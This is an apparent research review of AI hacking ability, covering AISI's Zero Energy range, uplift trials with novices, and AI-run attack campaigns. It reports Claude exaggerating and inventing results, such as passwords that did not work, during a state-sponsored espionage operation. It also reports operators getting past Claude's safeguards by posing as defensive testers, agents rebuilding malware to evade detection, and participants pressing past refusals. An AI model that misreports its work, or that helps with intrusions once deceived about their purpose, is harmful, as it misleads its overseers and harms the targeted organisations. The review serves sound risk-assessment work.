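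| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | n/a |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | n/a |

An unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that it was reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all the runs were on the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

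GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI allowed for The Last Ones in April, so giving models more tokens cannot alone explain the improvement since then.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It also objects to news coverage that compared the model's five hours breaking into a network with the designers' five months building one. That comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

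AISI was particularly struck that the models got in by doing original research on the network's protected services. They proposed explanations for what they saw, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model that can invent new techniques is harder to plan for than one that only repeats known techniques, because a network's designers can prepare for the known ones.

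Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it meets either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly under the second criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rating of "High".

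### How much the set-up helped

AISI had intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems, but it misconfigured the router, which let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first taking over any outward-facing machine. The models still had no login details. According to Thesis9, AISI says they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

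At Harrow, this would be a little like starting out already connected to the internal network that the bookkeeper's computer uses. The attacker would not have to write a convincing email or get an exploit past the document viewer. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a protected network once they have some access, but much weaker evidence that they can get that access. This also weakens the claim that they carried out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a widely used browser, provide some of the missing evidence, but no run on Zero Energy combined gaining access with taking over the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

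AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so its results, like ExploitGym's, don't show how much help an ordinary customer would get. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI added tighter safeguards before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and vets customers who want broader access. Safeguards offer less protection when people can download a model and modify it. AISI estimated that the open-weight model that did better on narrow tasks than on ranges was four to seven months behind the leading models. If that gap persists, people may be able to download a model with similar abilities in 2027.

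Some of the network's protections were missing or out of date. Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they worked badly on simulated computers. One of these, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, so turning it off may have made it easier to recover an administrator's password. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many companies install updates late, so the missing updates may not make the network much less realistic.

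Other differences could have made the task easier or harder. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services, which would give an attacker more ways in but also more to understand. It had no real employees who could fall for a fraudulent email. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI adds that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

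### Nobody to answer the alarm

Most sizeable companies have people who watch for intrusions, or pay another firm to do it. In April AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the protective software, but no people or AI systems respond when it detects something.

| | April's ranges | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
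| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Protective software | Little or none | Yes, on each computer |
| Starting access | Connection to the network | Connection to the network, with more access than intended |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Cost of setting off an alarm | None | None, unless the software blocks the action |

Active defenders would make failed attempts much riskier for the attacker. In the earlier example, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps and could retry each failed step once had a 72% chance of completing all 32. If every failure also had a one-in-five chance of alerting somebody who would shut the attack down, that chance would fall to about 40%. The Astra models form and test hypotheses, which probably involves many failures, and a median of 15.4 hours would give a security team plenty of time to notice them. A model that detected that it was being monitored might act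 more carefully, though, and AISI's test can't show how much that would slow it down.

Human defenders also miss a lot. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff from the US cybersecurity agency played attackers at two real organisations. They gained control of the main Windows network at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A simulated network without defenders would have been a fairly realistic model of the other organisation.

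Automatic protection may not be able to replace an alert security team. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading models could alter their malicious code to get past the defences on individual computers. The models could also advance through networks resembling those of real companies, although they completed only some of the tasks.

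The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results before there had been a test with defenders. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That seems reasonable even if good defenders could have stopped every run, since many organisations have weaker networks than Zero Energy and nobody watching them at night.

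### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, has developed a commercial test of whole attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a trial of 18 American and Chinese models, with two separate scores.

The Vulnerability Research Score measures how well a model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. An easy test uses planted flaws in a small section of a program, and a difficult one requires finding unknown flaws in a large section. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on a realistic company network, from reconnaissance to control of the network. Each model attempts the attack both with and without login details. Booz Allen calculates this score from the network's logs, so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming to have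 taken over a machine.

The overall index is the average of the two scores, one for finding flaws and one for progress through an attack. Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, from scores of 74 and 86 respectively. The average can hide a large gap between the two scores. A model that scored 80 for finding flaws and zero for attacking would have the same index, 40, as a model that scored 40 on both, but only the second would have made any progress in the simulated network.

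Booz Allen reports that only one of the 18 models could carry out the full attack, though it also says that four reached full control of the network, the last of its seven stages. The firm may have set a stricter standard for a full attack, such as success both with and without login details. Another four models got as far as moving between machines, two as far as stealing login details, and all but one of the 18 got into the network. Booz Allen later tested newer models and revised the ranking.

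The firm has an interest in these findings because it sells cybersecurity services and uses the results to argue that the United States must develop AI for both attack and defence faster. Scoring models from logs makes its measurements more credible, but the measurements don't establish that its policy advice is right. AISI's results for Mythos Preview support the basic finding that at least one model could complete a whole attack by the summer of 2026.

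Booz Allen's index is also evidence that a commercial interest in security doesn't prevent companies from measuring whole attacks. The firm sells defence, but it also wants the government to invest in offence, so it had a reason to test both.

### Almost level on bugs, far apart on networks

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on Zero Energy and on Irregular's short tests of vulnerability research and exploitation. On the short tests, Sol averaged 85% and Astra 100%. Sol never broke into Zero Energy, although its short-test score alone might have suggested that it would at least occasionally. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

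This is partly because the short tests had become too easy to show how much better Astra was. Irregular's harder tests on real systems and its multi-step CyScenarioBench separated the models more clearly. But even on those, Astra was ahead by a factor of two or three, a much smaller gap than one model always succeeding and the other always failing.

A modest difference in skill can produce a difference of this size when each step depends on the one before. Without retries, a model that succeeds at 85% of steps will complete 20 in a row about 4% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% will do so about two-thirds of the time. A bug count adds up separate successes, so a model that fails often can still reach a large total. That total gives little indication of how far the model would get through a chain of dependent steps.

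Evasion was the only skill at which Irregular had found Astra hardly better than Sol. Attackers need evasion most when defenders are watching, but Zero Energy had no active defenders and so barely tested it.

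## How much AI helps an unskilled attacker

The models worked alone when they attacked the UK institute's simulated networks. Many people who might misuse a model don't know how to break into a computer, and the institute's results don't show how much further they would get with a model's help.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is the difference between how often people succeed with AI and how often similar people succeed without it. The difference must be "attributable to AI access", in the words of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so the most reliable way to measure uplift is to assign AI access at random.

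The group without AI should still be able to search the internet, as any real attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety rules, which count only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Under those rules, a model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, find and exploit valuable new flaws. A model could make complete beginners competent at using old exploits without reaching that threshold, so a claim about uplift needs to specify whose performance improved and at which tasks.

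Suppose 100 beginners with a search engine try to break into a practice copy of Harrow Freight's network, and 5 succeed. Another 100 try with a search engine and an AI model, and 15 succeed. The uplift from the model is 10 percentage points.

The bug-finding projects did not compare beginners with and without the same tools, so a bug count doesn't provide either of those success rates. A model's score when working alone isn't enough either. Even if the model in the example could break into Harrow by itself nine times in ten, the beginners gained only 10 points from it, perhaps because they asked it poor questions or misunderstood its advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. A person can also help a model that gets stuck, so that the two together do better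 than the model alone.

How much a model helps an attacker on each attempt is only part of the risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that testers also need to study whether attackers adopt the models and how much damage attackers could do with them.

### Meta's study of 62 employees

Meta ran an early study of uplift on Llama 3 405B, the largest of the models it was releasing to the public. For the study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half were "novices" with technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

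Each volunteer had an hour to take full control of a practice computer on Hack The Box's platform, with internet access but no AI. After a break of five to ten minutes, they had another hour to attack a different computer with Llama's help. This version of Llama had no safety filters. It could not run anything itself, so the volunteers copied text between the chatbot and the attacking machine.

Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. The volunteers recorded when they finished each phase, and a reviewer corrected their reports against a log of what they had typed.

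| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with AI | 22% more (39, against 32 without) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in completing phases | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with AI | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If AI made no difference to the novices, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about a third of the time (p = 0.34). The novices completed only about one phase each per hour with or without AI, and none of them gained full control of either computer.

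In the main text, Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible", which is a stronger claim than their data support. If completed phases are treated as independent events, the results are compatible with novices completing anything from about a quarter fewer phases with AI than without it to nearly twice as many. In the appendix, Wan and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that the difference could be due to the AI, chance or some bias in the design.

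Everyone used AI second, which is a likely source of bias. Wan and colleagues randomised which computer each volunteer attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should not matter much. But the volunteers may have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, which would make the AI look better than it was. Some also had meetings to get to by the end, which would make it look worse. Giving half of them AI in the first hour would have largely solved this problem.

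The volunteers' opinions were a poor substitute for measuring how much the AI helped. Most novices thought it had helped them learn faster, but participants' ratings of it barely correlated with how much faster they had worked.

Even a precise result would have applied only to Meta's employees, who probably know much more about computers than most people with no hacking experience. The challenges were also easy by Hack The Box's standards, and an hour is very little time to learn. Wan and colleagues wanted a larger sample but did not have enough supervisors, volunteers or Hack The Box accounts. A crash-based test of a model needs none of these, which is one plausible reason that studies with people are rare.

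### Meta's ransomware test

Wan and colleagues also tested whether models could attack by themselves. They based the test on the methods of ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment. Llama 3 405B, GPT-4 Turbo, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and a smaller Llama model made 85 attempts in total. In each attempt, the model could send up to 100 rounds of commands from a Linux machine to a Windows server, and it saw the output of each round before choosing the next.

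The researchers made it fairly easy to get in by giving the models a short list of leaked logins, one of which worked, and setting up another account with an easily guessed password. The models were good at scanning the server and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to run an exploit failed. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo moved some data around the network, but no model completed any of the tasks the researchers classed as high-risk.

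Wan and colleagues concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents based on Llama 3. That was probably right for agents as simple as theirs. But they did not try more elaborate prompting or tools, and they cited Naptime, which a month earlier had greatly raised models' scores on Meta's previous benchmark. Their test was a better guide to what a careless attacker could do with Llama 3 than to the most anyone could do with it.

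In July 2024, when Google's Naptime was measuring crashes, Meta examined both help for beginners and autonomous attacks. Verdict reports that the UK institute's initial research, with the security company Trail of Bits, had also looked at whether language models made cyberattacks easier for novices, and found that they could help with some tasks. Meta has products to sell, and it published defensive tools alongside its tests. But it was about to let anyone download its models, so it had a reason to find out how attackers might use them. It also had an interest in finding that the models were of little use to attackers.

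### RAND's randomised trial

RAND's trial for the UK institute was larger and better designed than Meta's study. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges that covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They randomly assigned half the participants to have access to AI, so practice with AI and enthusiasm for it should have been similar in both groups. The group with access used models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

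The challenges formed three attack chains, and participants had to work through each from start to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with more technical experience. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. At Harrow, the equivalent would be a thief who normally gives up after failing to install a scanning tool, but with AI gets a list of the firm's computers. This matters even if the thief gets no further that day, because people who don't give up have more time to learn.

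Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI helps slower people finish, their times raise the average for the AI group but not for the group without AI, so AI could save more time than these figures suggest.

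In RAND's study, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed at least three more messages to get past the refusal. Meta's volunteers used an unfiltered model. RAND's result is therefore closer to what an ordinary customer would gain, and it could underestimate what someone would gain from a model without safeguards.

### What 157 participants can rule out

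A trial can find no statistically significant effect even if AI made a difference. The size of the effect it can rule out depends on how many people took part and how many succeeded.

In an invented example, 78 of the 157 participants are novices, with 39 in each group. Twelve of those without AI and 19 of those with AI complete the easiest chain, a difference of 18 percentage points, the same as RAND found. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 3 points worse with AI to 39 points better. Such a result would rule out AI seriously harming novices' performance, but AI might still give them no help or a great deal of it.

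A trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 30 points, but it would miss a true improvement of 18 points about three times in five. RAND's statistically insignificant result on the easiest chain is therefore quite likely even if AI helps novices substantially.

The comparison between 18 points and 5 points is even less reliable, because both numbers are uncertain. AI may also have had little room to improve technical participants' results, if most of them could complete the easiest chain without it. In that case, the difference would not show that beginners are better at using AI.

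The harder chains provide stronger evidence. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, the true success rate for similar people would probably be below 4%. Almost everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so a chatbot from 2025 did not usually enable people like these to complete a difficult attack in a day's work.

A small improvement in attackers' success rate can matter if enough people try. If AI raised the rate from 1% to 3%, then 100,000 attempts would produce 2,000 more successful attacks. A trial would need more than 750 people in each group to detect that change reliably. A trial also recruits its participants, so it can't show how many more people would attempt an attack because AI made it seem manageable.

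Real attackers can also avoid the difficult chains by looking for easier victims. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

Another study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a statistically significant effect with only 38 novices, perhaps because it gave credit for partial progress. It studied "script kiddies", people who attack with other people's code because they can't write their own. The researchers designed eight attack tasks that a beginner might realistically attempt, and divided each into steps that looked harmless in isolation.

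The novices made 101 attempts in total. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 3.5% of the time.

A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was not statistically significant. It estimated a 59% chance (confidence interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. A 50% chance would mean no difference. Overall, the evidence favours a modest benefit. That is compatible with RAND's results, since someone can get one step further and still fail to complete the attack.

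Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained the most, closing 47% of the gap with the best performers. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean. People who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next even without help, so comparing the same people in two settings can exaggerate how much the weakest benefited.

When researchers tested ten models separately, the models rarely refused the individual steps of an attack, even though they recognised the danger when asked about it in another test. Experts had checked the steps used in this study, but an unskilled attacker would still have to divide an attack into suitable steps. Safeguards that examine one request at a time may therefore protect better against attackers who don't know what to ask for than against those who do.

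### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. In its 72-hour NeuroGrid contest, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, against 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Across all participants, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69.

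Hack The Box calls this a "controlled comparison". Teams with and without AI faced the same challenges, but they chose whether to use it, so the contest was not a trial of how much AI helps people. Entering as an AI team required connecting an agent to the contest's systems, which may have put off people who were only curious.

Differences between the teams could account for the whole gap even if AI were useless. Suppose that 80% of serious teams and 20% of casual ones solve at least one challenge, whether or not they use AI. If 43% of the human-only teams and 88% of the AI teams were serious, their success rates would be 46% and 73%, as in NeuroGrid. AI probably did help, but we can't tell from the contest how much.

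The results have also led to conflicting headlines about beginners. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) says that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it. Both can be true, because AI may have helped weaker teams solve harder challenges, which would probably take longer and raise their average time.

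Each AI team had people overseeing its agents, and the published figures don't separate the people's work from the agents'. That division matters a great deal for a beginner, who may need very little skill to leave the work to an agent but needs at least some to understand an AI's advice.

### Handing the attack to Claude Code

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) later gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models that were publicly available in April. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, including the ones that people with chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. The model use cost less than $20 in total.

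The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. People mostly intervened only when a process stopped responding. Participants using a chatbot had needed to understand its answers, type the right commands, interpret the results and ask useful follow-up questions. Claude Code could run the commands and read the results itself.

The main question about beginners is therefore now whether they can delegate the attack to AI, rather than how much its advice improves their hacking. A beginner who delegates successfully gains an ability without gaining the skill, a distinction related to the one in the title of Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

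Delegation also makes a model's own score much more relevant to uplift. If an agent can solve a challenge every time, a beginner's chance of success is roughly the chance that they can install the agent, give it a suitable goal and keep it running. If six in ten beginners could do that, the uplift on a challenge that almost none of them could solve alone would be nearly 60 percentage points, far more than RAND found with chatbots. The six-in-ten figure is the uncertain part of this calculation, and RAND did not measure it.

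Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without hacking expertise. The inference is reasonable, but they describe no new trial with novices. The simple instructions came from researchers who knew that every challenge had a solution and could presumably tell a stalled program from a slow one. A beginner might abandon a run that was about to succeed, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. Beginners could also ask the agent for help with either problem, so it is hard to guess how often these mistakes would matter.

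The follow-up can't show how much of the change came from delegation, because the participants had used older models as chatbots, while Claude Code used newer models as agents. Testing the 2025 models as agents, or giving new participants the 2026 models as chatbots, would help separate the two effects. The combined effect matters more to someone worried about attacks in 2026, since attackers can use the newer models as agents.

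In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. That is a fair concern, but the run's time and cost were lower than a fresh attack would have required.

The targets also had no defenders trying to detect Claude Code or shut it out, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them. They point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which a hacking puzzle can't measure. A beginner who delegates an attack on Harrow to an agent may not know that the agent has set off an alarm, or what to do about it.

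Safeguards could still stop some beginners, because a company that runs a model can refuse requests or close accounts. Schneier on Security argues that this won't work in the long term, since people will share freely available models the way script kiddies share hacking tools. The article goes too far in claiming that these models already match the leading ones, but the lag that the UK institute estimated would only delay beginners' access to capable models without safeguards. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges with models now well behind the best.

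### A reporter's six hours

Otto (2026), a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, had never looked for a software flaw and claims to be better with words than with code. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how Otto, in six hours and with two free AI models, found, tested and reported a flaw in a WordPress plugin (a website add-on) with more than 40,000 active installations. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

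Before the search began, Google's Gemini suggested looking at plugins that manage files. Otto wanted a widely used one that researchers had not examined as thoroughly as Linux. Otto then installed the plugin and searched its code for a term the AI had supplied, treating unfamiliar words "like directions on a map". Otto was closer to following the AI's advice than to delegating the work to it, and the search still produced a valid find.

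Otto's case shows that such a find is possible, but one success can't show how often beginners succeed, especially since people who find nothing seldom write articles about it. As a security reporter, Otto also knows more than most beginners about which flaws matter and where to report them. The case didn't include a comparison without AI, although it seems very unlikely that someone who didn't know the basic terms would have found the flaw in an afternoon with a search engine.

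Otto succeeded completely by the standard of a bug-finding project. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in administrator's browser submit a change the administrator did not intend. To exploit it, an attacker would still have needed to find a site that used the plugin and get its administrator to trigger the forged request.

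## Attack campaigns run by AI

Someone who can delegate one attack to an AI agent might also delegate a thousand. Instead of singling out Harrow Freight, a thief with that many agents could have them try every haulage firm with a website, and could sell whatever they stole.

### What a campaign test would have to record

Running a campaign is harder than attacking a single firm. The thief or the agents must choose the targets, and the agents must work on many at once without confusing one firm's passwords with another's. They also need to avoid detection for longer, because a security company that recognises the attack at one firm can warn the others. And one thief can't run a thousand attacks if each takes hours of a person's attention.

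But a campaign can also succeed with much less reliable AI, since the agents can fail at most firms and still make money. A test would therefore have to record more than whether a model can break into a network:

- the number of targets, and whether people or the AI chose them
- the share of targets at which the AI achieved the attacker's goal
- the total cost, including the cost of failed attacks
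- the time that people spent on each target
- how often the AI reported a success that had not happened
- how soon defenders noticed the campaign, and how well the attacks worked after that

### The cost of robbing a thousand firms

In an invented example, agents attack 1,000 haulage firms at $50 each and get into 2% of them. The thief pays $50,000 for 20 intrusions, or $2,500 each. If the average victim paid a $20,000 ransom, the thief would make a $350,000 profit, even though 98% of the attacks failed. A tester who gave the same agents only ten attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would see no successes about 82% of the time.

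The thief's own time matters too. At ten minutes per firm, the campaign takes about four weeks of full-time work (about 167 hours). At four hours per firm, it takes about two years.

Choosing targets well would make the campaign much cheaper. Suppose a $1 check of each firm could identify the 100 weakest, including all 20 that the agents can break into. The thief would spend $1,000 on checks and $5,000 on attacks, or $300 per intrusion, and would make 900 fewer attacks, each of which might alert somebody.

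Now suppose there is no such check, and a security company recognises the attack after the tenth firm. It shares a warning that stops 90% of the intrusions that would otherwise have succeeded.

| What happens | Firms attacked | Expected intrusions | Total cost | Cost per intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 1,000 | 20 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| The warning goes out and the thief carries on | 1,000 | 2.2 | $50,000 | about $23,000 |
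| The warning goes out and the thief stops | 10 | 0.2 | $500 | $2,500 |
| The thief defeats each warning by spending $500 on new tools after every ten firms | 1,000 | 20 | $99,500 | about $5,000 |

Early detection ruins this campaign unless the thief can replace the tools cheaply. But a warning only helps firms that the agents have not attacked yet. If the agents attack all 1,000 firms in an afternoon and the warning takes a day, it protects none of them, so an attacker who is fast enough doesn't need to avoid detection.

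### Nineteen models against 300 servers

The nearest controlled evidence comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks by 19 models on 300 separate simulated servers. Each server ran one program with a publicly known flaw, alongside one or three others with no known flaws. The researchers put each of 30 flaws, which became public between 2015 and 2025, on ten servers.

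A model received only the server's address, the goal of taking control and some standard hacking tools, including a large collection of ready-made exploits. It had three attempts at each server, with limited time and steps. Luo and colleagues counted a success if the model could run commands on the server by the end of at least one attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, gaining control of 69.3% of the servers with one extra program and 68.7% of those with three. The weakest model managed 12.0% and 10.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking, which anyone can download, succeeded on just over half. Having three extra programs instead of one made little difference, so the better models could usually work out which part of a server to attack.

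These servers are a reasonable stand-in for a machine that someone connected to the internet and forgot to update, but not for a typical target, because every one of them had a serious flaw. If 5% of the 1,000 haulage firms had such a server, a model that broke into 69.3% of the vulnerable ones would get into about 35 firms, or 3.5%. That would be enough for a profitable campaign at $50 per firm, but the 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends on it as much as on the model's skill.

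Counting the best of three attempts also raises the score. The success rate for a single attempt could be from about 23% to 69%, depending on how many of the three attempts worked on each server the model took over. A real attacker can often try again, though each failure adds to the risk of detection.

The results are less precise than one might expect from 300 servers. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for two of the models as if the 150 servers in each group were independent, but those servers have only 30 distinct flaws among them. If a model that can exploit a flaw on one server can usually exploit it on the other servers with that flaw, the top score is uncertain by about 16 points in either direction.

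The scores may also be too low. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools, such as a missing exploit, and a determined attacker could supply better ones. The newest models they tested came out in December 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Luo and colleagues stress that taking over one server is only a first step. Their models did not have to move through a network or steal anything, and they faced no active defenders or decoy systems. The models did not choose their targets, and no defender could use what happened on one server to protect another. The study therefore measures only one of the quantities a campaign test needs, the success rate, and only for the beginning of an attack.

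Repeatability also matters because a campaign repeats similar attacks many times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against an identical decoy system, with the same instructions every time. Each model fully exploited the decoy in between 25 and 85 of its runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 56 times and used 98 different attack strategies. Such variety might make it harder for a defender who has seen one attack to recognise the next, but Erdem's experiment had no defenders, so it did not test this.

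### Anthropic's espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

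Human operators chose the targets. Claude scouted several of them at once, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms and telling it that the work was defensive testing.

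Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and gives two examples of how the time divided:

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw, then exploring the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these examples, people account for only about 4–5% of the working time, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10–20%. Anthropic does not explain how it measured effort, so its figure of 80–90% for the AI's share should be treated as a rough estimate. The number of minutes people spend is more useful for judging how far a campaign could grow. If each target required only these two tasks, one operator could handle 1,000 targets in 117 to 500 hours.

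That calculation is probably too generous to the attackers. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The two examples also describe tasks that succeeded, while the attackers apparently failed to breach most of the 30 targets.

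Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude sent back, which is much better evidence than a victim normally has. But it could not see any work the group did with other models or by hand. The company did not name any victims or publish technical traces that outside investigators could look for in their own systems.

Some outsiders have therefore been cautious. AI CERTs mentions researchers who point out that the case has had little independent validation. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, Forrester welcomed the disclosure and considered the operation much more sophisticated than the malware Google had described shortly before, but called it a use of AI that "borders on being agentic". That wording fits the evidence fairly well, since people still made the main decisions.

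### The campaigns that followed

Later cases resolve some of these doubts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. This time Anthropic published technical traces for several cases. In July, Microsoft had described the theft method used in part of one operation. This is outside evidence that the operation was real, but not of how much of it AI carried out.

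That operation was Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. This is an example of the last row of the haulage table, and it is worrying because defenders rely on detection forcing attackers to put work into new tools each time. Anthropic says attackers can stay ahead of detection in this way "at least in theory", but does not report how often a rebuilt tool succeeded.

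Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adapting a single method slightly for each. The campaign resembled the invented one in form, but the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed. Counting the companies attacked would therefore make the campaign look more successful than it was.

One activist avoided paying for the AI by running a campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. If the thief in the haulage example also used stolen keys, most of the $50 cost per firm might disappear, and the thefts would be profitable at a far lower success rate.

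In most of these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic warns that it selected the most notable cases, so they show what some attackers can do rather than what is typical. It thinks that commentators focus on AI-written exploits but that AI increases the risk more by speeding up the whole attack chain, a view that bears directly on bug counts.

### Google's exposed server

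The best public evidence of attacks without a person directing each step comes from *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Google's analysts found a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the system on that server, exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents. The system compared popular web software before and after an update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

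An AI system running an attack campaign can target people who have not yet installed a patch. Each patch from a bug-finding project protects those who install it, but it may also reveal a flaw that the system can exploit on computers without the patch. A count of fixes includes the benefit but not the added risk to people who update late.

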